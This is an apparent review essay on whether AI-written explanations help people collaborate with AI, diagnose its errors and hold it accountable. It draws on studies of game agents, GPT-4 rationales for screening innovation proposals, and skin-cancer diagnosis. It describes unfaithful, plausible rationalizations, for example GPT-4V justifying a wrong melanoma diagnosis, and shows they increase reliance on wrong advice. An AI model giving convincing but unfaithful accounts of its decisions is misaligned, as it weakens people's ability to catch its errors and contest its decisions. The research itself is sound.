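# Natural-Language Explanations by AI Systems: Do They Help People Work with AI, Find Its Errors and Hold It to Account?

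## What an AI's explanation is, and the three claims made for it

Many AI systems now give a reason along with their answer. Someone thinking of buying a used car can show a chatbot the listing and be told that the car is overpriced because the mileage is high for its age and the photographs show wear on the driver's seat. The verdict "overpriced" on its own is a bare recommendation. The reasons given for it are a natural-language explanation, which is a text in ordinary language, written by an AI system, that purports to state why a system recommended or did something.

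Explanations in words are one branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Other techniques score each feature of the input, or highlight the words or image regions that most affected the result. These displays take some practice to interpret, whereas anyone can read a sentence about mileage. But how easy the sentence is to read has no bearing on whether it describes the system accurately, which depends partly on where the sentence came from.

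Sometimes a separate model writes the explanation. It is given a record of what the system did and in what situation, perhaps with a simplified summary of how the system usually behaves, and turns this into prose. This is useful for robots and game-playing agents, which choose actions but produce no language. Because the separate model played no part in the decision, its explanation is an inference from the information it was given.

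A language model can also give a self-explanation, which is an explanation of its own output or behaviour, typically after a user has asked why. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, states that the model generates the explanation by the same process that generated the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a self-explanation as the model's first-hand account of how it reached its answer. The explanation may be coherent even when the answer is wrong.

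In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The steps can therefore influence the answer, which an explanation written afterward cannot do, but they may still leave out whatever decided it. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, so a fair experiment has to hold the advice fixed and vary only whether people see the reasons.

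### Plausible and faithful

An explanation's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose the used-car model learned from listings in which the overpriced cars were mostly photographed in showrooms, and it now labels any car photographed indoors as overpriced. Photographing the car outside would change the verdict, but halving its mileage would not. "The mileage is high" is then a plausible but unfaithful explanation. "The photographs show an indoor background" is faithful, and although most buyers would find it absurd, it is more useful to anyone who has to repair the model. Neither plausibility nor faithfulness settles whether the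 verdict is right, since the car may be overpriced anyway.

Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so readers' ratings measure only plausibility. Tests of faithfulness have to look at the model's behaviour, for example by altering the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a test of this sort and found that one style of prompting made self-explanations closer to human ones but less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its use.

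An unfaithful explanation can still improve users' decisions, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system produced its answers.

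### Three claims and how to test them

Developers and researchers hope for several different benefits from explanations, and it helps to state each as a prediction that could fail.

The claim about collaboration is that people make better decisions when they see a recommendation with an explanation than when they see the same recommendation without one. Advice from a competent system usually helps by itself, so a comparison with people who work alone would count the benefit of the advice as a benefit of the explanation. A stricter control is a placebo explanation, which is worded like a reason but carries no information about the decision. The claim does not require the explanation to be faithful, as the punctuation example shows.

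If explanations help with error diagnosis, people who have the explanation should find a known fault more often than people who don't. Experimenters need to know the fault to score the attempts, so they often plant one. The fault may be in the output, such as a false step in a calculation, or in the task specification, which is the set of instructions, examples or reward function that defines what the system should aim for. When the specification is at fault, the system may be doing exactly what it was instructed to do, and an explanation helps only if it reveals the aim that was specified wrongly or vaguely.

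The claim about accountability is that an explanation lets outsiders establish the reasons for a decision and contest them. Outsiders are people who neither built nor run the system, and they are often the people it made the decision about. This claim does depend on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here. The defendant could completely refute the stated reason without addressing the model's real one.

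Evidence for one claim does not support another. An explanation could improve a buyer's decisions on average yet be useless in an appeal, or the reverse.

### What team accuracy hides

For collaboration the usual measure is team accuracy, the share of cases in which the person, having seen the AI's advice, ends up with the right answer. This figure mixes two abilities. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure them separately. The agreement rate is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person follows it. The recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person rejects it and gives the right answer. If p stands for the AI's accuracy, then a fraction p of the cases comes with correct advice and a fraction 1 − p with wrong advice, and so

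team accuracy = p × agreement rate + (1 − p) × recovery rate.

The identity holds when each case has exactly one right answer. In a yes-or-no task, a person who rejects wrong advice is automatically right. With five options, that person must still find the right answer, and the recovery rate counts only those who do. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong.

The overall share of advice that people follow cannot replace the two rates. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They score 100% if they override only its wrong advice, but 33.3% if they override only its correct advice.

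An explanation can have a considerable effect without changing accuracy. In an invented example, buyers judge whether 100 used-car listings are fairly priced or overpriced, with help from an AI that is right about 80 of them. One group sees only the AI's verdicts, and another also sees its explanations.

| | Bare recommendation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (80 cases, correct advice) | 90%: 72 right | 95%: 76 right |
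| Recovery rate (20 cases, wrong advice) | 60%: 12 right | 40%: 8 right |
| Team accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Good advice rejected | 8 cases | 4 cases |
| Bad advice followed | 8 cases | 12 cases |

The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI. As a result, they accepted good advice in four cases where they would have overruled it, and missed the AI's error in four cases where they would have caught it. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For a used car, it may not matter much. It matters more where people are there mainly to catch the AI's errors, because the number they missed rose by half.

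Accuracy stays the same when recovery falls by p/(1 − p) times as much as agreement rises. With an AI that is right 80% of the time the factor is four, and at 75% it is three. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. Suppose people in a yes-or-no task follow the AI ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Agreement rises by ten points and recovery falls by ten, but at p = 80% team accuracy still rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Because indiscriminate trust raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time, a gain in accuracy alone is weak evidence that people have understood anything.

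### From game agents to decision aids

One early line of work on explanations in words began with the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. An agent that learns such a game by trial and error picks its moves by comparing numerical values, which mean little to a lay person. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to play while thinking aloud and obtained 225 pairs of a move and a remark. From these they wrote a grammar that could generate many similar remarks, and they trained a neural network to translate a game state and a move into a sentence.

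They called the method "AI rationalization" because its explanations were meant to resemble what a human player would have said and did not have to reflect how the agent had decided. They gave up that accuracy to get explanations that were fast and sounded familiar. They reasoned that the operator of a rescue robot that fails wants to know why, in order to try again, train the system further or report a bug. This is an early form of the claim that explanations help people diagnose errors. In their user study, however, fifty-three people watched three robots fetch food packages in identical ways and ranked them by how satisfying their expressions were. One robot voiced rationales, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. The robot that voiced rationales ranked highest. Half of the videos showed a failure, but participants did not have to work out what had gone wrong.

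In a later, larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 spoken remarks from 60 players and trained two versions of the generator. One received only a seven-by-seven window around the frog and produced short rationales such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The other received the whole board and produced longer rationales with more apparent planning. A group of 128 people rated both kinds well above randomly chosen remarks. When another 65 people compared the two, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board rationales and 15 in the other. If a robot had just made a mistake, 46 would want the whole-board kind from it and 17 the other kind.

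Two details of the design limit what we can conclude from these preferences. Human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no agent's decision for the rationales to be faithful to. The whole-board rationales, which people preferred by about three to one, could also cite things a learning agent never took in, because such an agent had needed only the small window to play well.

Between these two studies, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) treated rationalization, which Ehsan and colleagues had set as their goal, as a failure to avoid. The paper, largely from the AI company DeepMind, set out a research agenda for getting agents to do what their users intend. In reward modelling, people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns from the feedback what they want, and the agent is trained to score well by that model. Leike,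 Krueger and colleagues hoped that natural language might make the learned model much easier to interpret. They added that the model's internal representations would probably not match short phrases by default, and that developers would have to train for the match "without producing rationalizations".

The same agenda contains an argument that explanations help with error diagnosis. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where a bare answer gives the user nothing to inspect. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This argument shows that readers could check an explanation, but it doesn't show that they do.

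By 2023 general-purpose language models could write the explanations without needing a collection of human remarks. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, used a simulated search-and-rescue task in which a medic and an engineer move through a grid of 20 rooms, the engineer clearing rubble and the medic treating victims. They first train a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no rules, to imitate the agent's choices. To explain a particular move, they trace its path through the tree, which may include checks on which nearby rooms the agent has already explored. They then put that path into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4, which writes the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the tree only approximates how the agent decides, so the rules on the path are ones that the agent "may have reasoned with".

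The main evidence that the explanations helped was that readers judged them helpful. In the first study, 32 participants chose between pairs of explanations. They preferred GPT-4's text to a mechanical rendering of the same decision path, and did not prefer a human expert's text to GPT-4's. A second paper, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), reported the same pattern in 1,106 judgments from 40 people. The researchers also checked samples by hand, which gave stronger evidence. In 20 cases, the agent's move fitted two strategies, and the agent was exploring every room before doing anything else. Explanations built on the decision path named that strategy in 18 of the 20. GPT-4's explanations without the path never did, because they were based on the assumption that the agent would deal with rubble and victims immediately.

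The readers' judgments are harder to rely on, as the second paper shows. For comparison, the researchers also generated explanations from a handful of the agent's past moves instead of the decision path, and half of these contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. Participants liked the flawed explanations no less than the sound ones, even though the display showed them what happened next. They either did not notice the errors or were not bothered by them.

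Studies of people who make decisions with AI advice are a harder test of explanations, since the decisions can be compared with a right answer. The best known, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), had 1,626 participants. It was designed to avoid a flaw in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. In those experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than both the people alone and the team. In one on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0% and the team 74.6%, so the explanations had at best led people to follow the AI more often, when they would have scored higher by always following it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, with scores of 84% on the sentiment of beer and book reviews and 65% on questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American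 entrance exam that tests logical reasoning.

People with AI advice did better than both the AI alone and unaided people on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. On beer reviews, the teams scored 89% without explanations and 88% with the simplest kind. Although the average barely changed, explaining the AI's preferred answer on the beer reviews and LSAT questions improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes unaided.

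The study applies only loosely to AI-written prose, though it is often a starting point for scepticism about explanations in general. Its control group saw the AI's confidence score as well as its recommendation, which is a harder comparison to beat than a recommendation alone. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted passages. Only the LSAT questions had prose explanations, and one of the researchers wrote these by condensing a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and composing supporting arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. An argument generated by a model for a wrong answer might have had more obvious flaws.

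*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 320 people read a short table of facts about a person and predicted either income or success in a school course. Some saw only a prediction from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and others also saw its explanation, in a neutral or a more or less persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

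*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations had a small benefit. Its 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right in 75% of cases. Explanations raised the agreement rate from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the recovery rate went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. By the identity, accuracy should have risen by about three percentage points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9), and it did. The study found no sign that explanations affected people differently when the advice was wrong. Accuracy rose because people followed the advice more and it was usually right. Even the most accurate group, which saw separate explained verdicts on the photographs and on the specifications as well as the overall one, reached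 only 66.9%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every overall verdict.

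## Screening innovation proposals with and without the AI's reasons

The used-car buyers rejected bad advice slightly less often when it came with reasons, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. A field experiment found a much larger drop at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that runs yearly competitions for social enterprises. The programme's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge drew 531 submissions. Staff usually discard about half of the submissions before external judges read the rest. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), studied whether advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 would change this initial screening, and whether including reasons with the advice made a difference.

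The researchers picked 48 submissions at random and recruited 228 people to screen them. Seventy-two were experts, meaning MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156, whom they call community screeners, were 113 undergraduates on a business analytics course and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. Together, the 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions.

### The task and the advice

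To advance, a submission had to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge question, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. MIT Solve's staff regard the first and last criteria as matters of judgment and the other three as objective.

GPT-4 assessed each submission with five prompts, one per criterion. Each prompt contained examples of passes and failures from the previous year's competition. The model wrote step-by-step reasoning, summarised it in a short explanation, and then gave a percentage for how likely the submission was to meet the criterion. The researchers counted anything under 75% as a failure, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary and set to suit MIT Solve's aim of removing more than half of the submissions. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 submissions.

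The rationales that screeners saw were about 200 words long. GPT-4 wrote its reasons before its score, so the reasons could affect the score. Lane and colleagues nonetheless warn against reading the reasons as a record of how the model decided, and describe them as plausible narratives that fit its output.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order. The conditions were no recommendation, GPT-4's bare recommendation (a pass or fail on each criterion), and that recommendation with the rationales. Even the bare recommendation told screeners which criterion a submission had failed. In every condition, screeners could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so some AI text was available even without a recommendation. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each submission.

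### Who followed the advice, and when

The table gives the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's, whether or not GPT-4 was right. The screeners in the first column did not see its verdict, so their figures only show how often they would have agreed anyway. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Decisions that matched GPT-4's | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
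|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 advised passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 advised rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| ... on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| ... on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the change in people's decisions came from getting the AI's advice, with or without its reasons. An August 2025 abstract of the study reports as its main result that people with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, roughly the difference between 54% and 73%. The rationales added two points. They made no difference when GPT-4 advised passing a submission, and no reliable difference when it advised rejecting one on objective grounds. But when it advised rejecting one on subjective grounds, they raised compliance by about 12 points (p = 0.006).

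This asymmetry arose because unaided screeners passed 68% of submissions and GPT-4 only 42%. Its advice to pass therefore mostly matched what screeners would have done anyway, while its advice to reject had more room to change their minds. In interviews, the researchers learned that screeners often passed a submission when they saw no clear reason to reject it. "No prototype" is a clear reason even without an explanation, and a screener can look for the prototype in the application. But "quality too low" is not clear on its own, so the 200 words of argument gave screeners more to base a decision on.

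Experts followed the AI's rejections about as readily as students did. By contrast, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a skin-cancer study in which clinicians caught more of the AI's errors than lay people did.

### Whether the decisions were any better

Following GPT-4 more often is an improvement only if GPT-4 is right. To judge that, the researchers had experts rate all the submissions and compared the ratings of those that screeners passed and those they rejected. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary of the study's latest version by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that there were four experts.

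The researchers have changed their interpretation of the results considerably since 2024, although the later versions of the paper analyse the same 3,002 decisions. Charles Ayoubi, one of the team, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that they had expected the rationales to stimulate people's thinking and so improve their decisions. The 2024 paper was mostly about compliance. It reported quality only in a supplementary analysis, where people who saw only the AI's recommendations selected better submissions than either people without AI or people who also saw rationales. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for executives, nevertheless called the version with rationales "particularly effective" because screeners were more likely to follow it.

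By October 2024 the researchers were more worried. In the abstract of a seminar talk, *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?* (UMass, 2024), they reported that rationales for subjective rejections had led screeners to doubt their own judgment and possibly to rely too much on the AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that AI recommendations led to better selections than no advice, with or without rationales, but that adding rationales brought no further gain in quality and might lead people to reject more high-potential ideas. The 2026 version of the paper goes further, and Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Wright calls the participants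 experienced evaluators, although half of them were undergraduates.

The versions therefore differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. Rationales did not improve on advice alone in any version, and the claim about collaboration depends on that comparison.

The most striking result is that the AI's rationales halved the rate of one kind of "productive override," the researchers' term for a screener rightly refusing the AI's advice. According to Ayoubi, when GPT-4 recommended rejecting submissions that the experts rated highly, screeners overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw a rationale. Okoone's summary adds that the rationales led screeners to pass fewer submissions that the experts would have rejected. Screeners with rationales were more willing to reject in general, which reduced one kind of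 mistake and increased the other. In a competition meant to find unusual ideas, rejecting a good one at the first stage is probably the worse mistake, because nobody looks at it again.

The 2024 figures suggest that the fall from 80% to 40% rests on very few submissions. Across all 28 that GPT-4 recommended rejecting, screeners overrode it roughly 40% of the time when they saw only its advice and 35% when they also saw its rationales. If the rationales had no effect on the other submissions, a 40-point fall on three or four of the 28 would produce this five-point difference. The number could be higher if rationales made people more willing to override GPT-4's correct rejections, but Okoone's summary suggests they made people less willing. About 21 people judged each submission in each condition, so the experiment measured reactions to these few quite well. It is much less certain that rationales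 for other wrongly rejected proposals would have the same effect.

It is also debatable whether GPT-4 was wrong about them. Nobody knows yet which of these ventures will succeed, and Lane and colleagues note that the quality of creative work is often hard to measure even after the idea is put into practice. Random disagreement among the experts is a minor problem, since it would tend to obscure differences between conditions. A shared bias is more serious because, if the experts were as lenient as the human screeners, anything that moved people toward GPT-4's stricter verdicts would look like a source of error. MIT Solve can advance only a limited number of submissions and might reasonably want stricter screening than its reviewers provide. The compliance figures are more reliable because they do not depend on the experts' ratings.

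### Does persuasive text replace checking?

In the 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, the researchers attribute the lost overrides to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that fluent prose convinces people whatever its merits, and that people who have the prose do less checking of their own.

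The evidence on effort is mixed. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on subjective grounds without explaining why, people who clicked more were more likely to agree with it. The researchers take this to mean that these people were looking for the reason behind the verdict, and that a rationale would have spared them the search. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on objective grounds and explained why, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, as one would expect if they checked the stated reason and found it false. The idea that people check an explanation when checking is easy fits this contrast at least as well as the idea that explanations persuade them. Clicking may also be as much a result of doubt as a cause of it. On average, the number of clicks differed only marginally between the conditions (p = 0.09),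 and the time per decision did not differ.

Even with equal time, screeners who read the AI's rationale had less time for the application itself. At around 240 words a minute, a 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds to read, a third of the total time. The rationales could therefore have reduced checking simply because they were long, without being especially persuasive.

Marusich and colleagues tested persuasion more directly by varying how persuasive the explanations were in their experiments on predicting incomes and school results. For each dataset, they assigned 40 people to each explanation style (neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive) and another 40 to see the prediction without an explanation. Each person judged 20 cases. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage skimming, and people learned after every case whether they had been right.

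The researchers predicted in advance that people would follow the AI more as the text became more persuasive, and that accuracy would fall accordingly. Neither prediction held. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly, and reliance fell back with the extreme ones. People also took much longer to decide after reading an extreme explanation, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen. They seem to have hesitated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasive text makes people stop thinking.

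These results count against a simple persuasion account, in which more rhetoric produces more compliance. Explanations may still persuade by seeming reasonable. The exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme explanations may have put readers off, while a sober paragraph could be more convincing because it does not seem written to persuade. GPT-4's rationales for MIT Solve were closer to the sober kind. The extra reliance on wrong predictions in these experiments also resembles the pattern at MIT Solve. However, participants had little to verify and no application to read, so the experiments could hardly show whether explanations replace checking.

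Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked whether well-written explanations are also useful. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then explained each forecast in up to 200 words, using a method whose text had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. The same two language models stood in for human lay readers and made 2,730 judgments about forecasts for 60 weeks. In every comparison below, they also had the numerical contribution of each input to the forecast, so the explanations mostly restated figures they could already see.

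| Judges' task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a second run with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast shifts if inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
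| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. For that task the researchers lowered the consumption figures for the cold season, raised them for the warm season, and had the model forecast from the false data. The explanations were largely faithful accounts of how the model had used these figures, but they left out that the figures were implausible for the time of year. Reading them made the judges half as likely to notice that something was wrong.

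Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. More exactly, by their estimates, the explanations made judges more inclined to approve any forecast, but not noticeably worse at telling sound forecasts from corrupted ones. The explanations roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable, whether it was sound or corrupted, although the estimate for sound forecasts is less certain. The screeners with rationales showed a similar general shift, but towards rejection.

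The placebo in the second row was an explanation written for a different week. Judges who read it were about as accurate and confident as those who read the right one. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, which goes somewhat beyond their data. On the five-point confidence scale, judges averaged 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real one, and the rise with the placebo just missed statistical significance. In the first run, adding an explanation to the figures did not raise confidence significantly either. The judges were also two language models, so the study is more useful as a reason to run the same tests on people than as evidence of how people react.

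Together, the experiments support a narrower account than the one in the 2026 version. Readers are more willing to accept the AI's verdict when it comes with reasons, even when the verdict is wrong. More forceful wording does not strengthen this effect, and none of these studies has yet shown that the effect occurs because people check less.

### Haste, pay and an old model

The screeners at MIT Solve had little incentive to be careful. They worked under time pressure for either course credit or a flat $15 to $20 that did not depend on the quality of their decisions. These conditions were the same with rationales and with bare recommendations, so they cannot explain why rationales did worse. But they do limit how far the result generalizes, and the 2025 abstract links the finding to "the high cognitive load of rapid innovation screening".

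Better incentives would probably reduce the problem but not remove it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions with access to AI advice that was always wrong. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the advice less and answered more accurately, but they were still far less willing than people without AI to admit that they did not know. The experiments did not compare explained with unexplained advice, so they do not show whether careful, well-paid screeners would have resisted the rationales.

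GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would presumably make fewer mistakes. Rationales that make people follow the AI more often would then be more likely to raise average accuracy, even if the remaining errors stayed just as hard to catch. It is less clear whether newer models also write more convincing rationales for their mistakes. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts on more recent models and, after comparing the texts, did not expect people to respond very differently, but they did not test the new explanations on people.

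MIT Solve has since started using its own screening tool, developed with the business schools at Harvard and the University of Washington. The tool sorts submissions into passes, failures and cases that a person should review. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff then audited 80 of the passes and failures without the constraints of an experiment. They agreed with 70 of the 80 verdicts but found more fault with the reasons. In 53% of the cases where staff and the tool both rejected a submission, staff found at least one of the tool's stated grounds incorrect, most often on how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology. Evidently, people assigned to examine the reasons could find faults in them even when the verdict was right. Staff judged 63% of the longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve decided that it was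 not yet ready to use them as feedback to rejected applicants.

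## Diagnosing skin conditions and scans: lay people, family doctors and radiologists

The decisions of MIT Solve's screeners could be judged only against the opinions of other experts, but a biopsy can settle whether a mole in a photograph is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Medical images therefore allow a clearer test of explanations, though the results of two experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict. In a study of skin conditions, lay people followed an AI's diagnosis more when it gave reasons, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and the reasons did not make family doctors measurably more accurate. In a study of scans, radiologists made better diagnoses when the AI explained its diagnosis step by step.

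### Lay people judging moles

For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 people without medical training and taught them the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles, with help from an image classifier that the researchers had trained. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten of the 12 (83.3%) for every participant, which is close to its real accuracy.

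All participants saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. One group, the bare-recommendation condition, saw nothing else. The other groups also saw a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the diagnosis, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or reasons in words.

The classifier doesn't produce text, so GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person in short bullet points. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis, so its explanations could describe the photograph accurately but could match the classifier's actual process only by chance.

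About half of the participants judged each photograph unaided and then again with the AI's help. The table gives the change between the two judgments in percentage points. The last column covers the family doctors, who had a different task.

| What people saw | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Family doctors, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
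| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| With reasons in words | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Across the four groups, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by accepting every diagnosis from the classifier. The group given reasons in words improved most overall. However, groups that gained more when the classifier was right also lost more when it was wrong, and in every group the loss was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. No explanation increased the gain without a matching loss, as it should have if it helped people tell good advice from bad.

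Wrong advice lowered accuracy more than correct advice raised it, because most people were right without help. If 70 people in 100 are right unaided, a correct diagnosis from the AI can help only the other 30, while a wrong one can mislead any of the 70.

The statistical evidence is stronger for this amplification than for the increase in average accuracy. Adding reasons to the diagnosis widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (p = 0.03). Overall accuracy was 2.9 points higher with reasons than with the diagnosis alone, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

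Averaged over all four groups, the AI's help raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11 points but left accuracy on melanomas almost unchanged. The average improvement therefore came almost entirely from fewer false alarms.

### How good the AI has to be

Whether explanations raise average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, because the accuracy identity weights the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice by how often each occurs. With a classifier that is right 83.3% of the time, advice raises average accuracy by 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7 points with reasons and by 0.833 × 8.6 − 0.167 × 14.6 ≈ 4.7 points without them, which matches the measured averages to within rounding. In 1,000 judgments, the reasons would add about 40 right answers where the classifier was right and remove about 11 where it was wrong.

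Xu and colleagues tested lay people at only one level of AI accuracy. The other rows below are a linear extrapolation that is not in their paper. It assumes the gains and losses would be the same with a better or worse AI.

| AI accuracy | Change with bare diagnosis | Change with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 83.3% (tested) | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
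| 55% | −1.8 | −2.1 |

The reasons raise lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lower it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI's accuracy p satisfies 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), which is at about 58%. Below that, lay people would do better with the diagnosis alone, and better still with no AI. The same calculation implies that the AI's advice lowers their accuracy if the AI is right less than about 61% of the time when it gives reasons, or 63% when it doesn't. On these numbers, any AI accurate enough to be worth consulting would give lay people higher average accuracy with reasons than without.

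The assumption is crude, because people who noticed frequent errors might trust the AI less, and a weaker classifier would probably also fail on easier photographs, where its mistakes are more obvious. The calculation also counts all errors alike. At 83.3% accuracy, the reasons would do more harm than good if each mistake they caused mattered about four times as much as each one they prevented (40 ÷ 11 ≈ 3.6). A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. But wrong advice can also cause a false alarm, as in one of the researchers' examples.

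### Accurate reasons for a wrong diagnosis

In that example, the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that its explanations rarely described signs that were absent, and more often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present.

This kind of error is hard for lay readers to catch by comparing the text with the photograph. An atypical mole can be lopsided without being cancerous, so they may see the asymmetry and take it as confirmation that the text is right. To see the mistake, they have to know how much harmless moles vary, which a short tutorial cannot teach.

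Three dermatologists graded the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right and the explanation had a low grade, text raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did, and about 9 points more than sets of similar images did. GPT-4V wrote each text explanation in a single attempt, and the researchers did not select or refine them. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade-press article, wrongly describes the poor explanations as intentionally poor.

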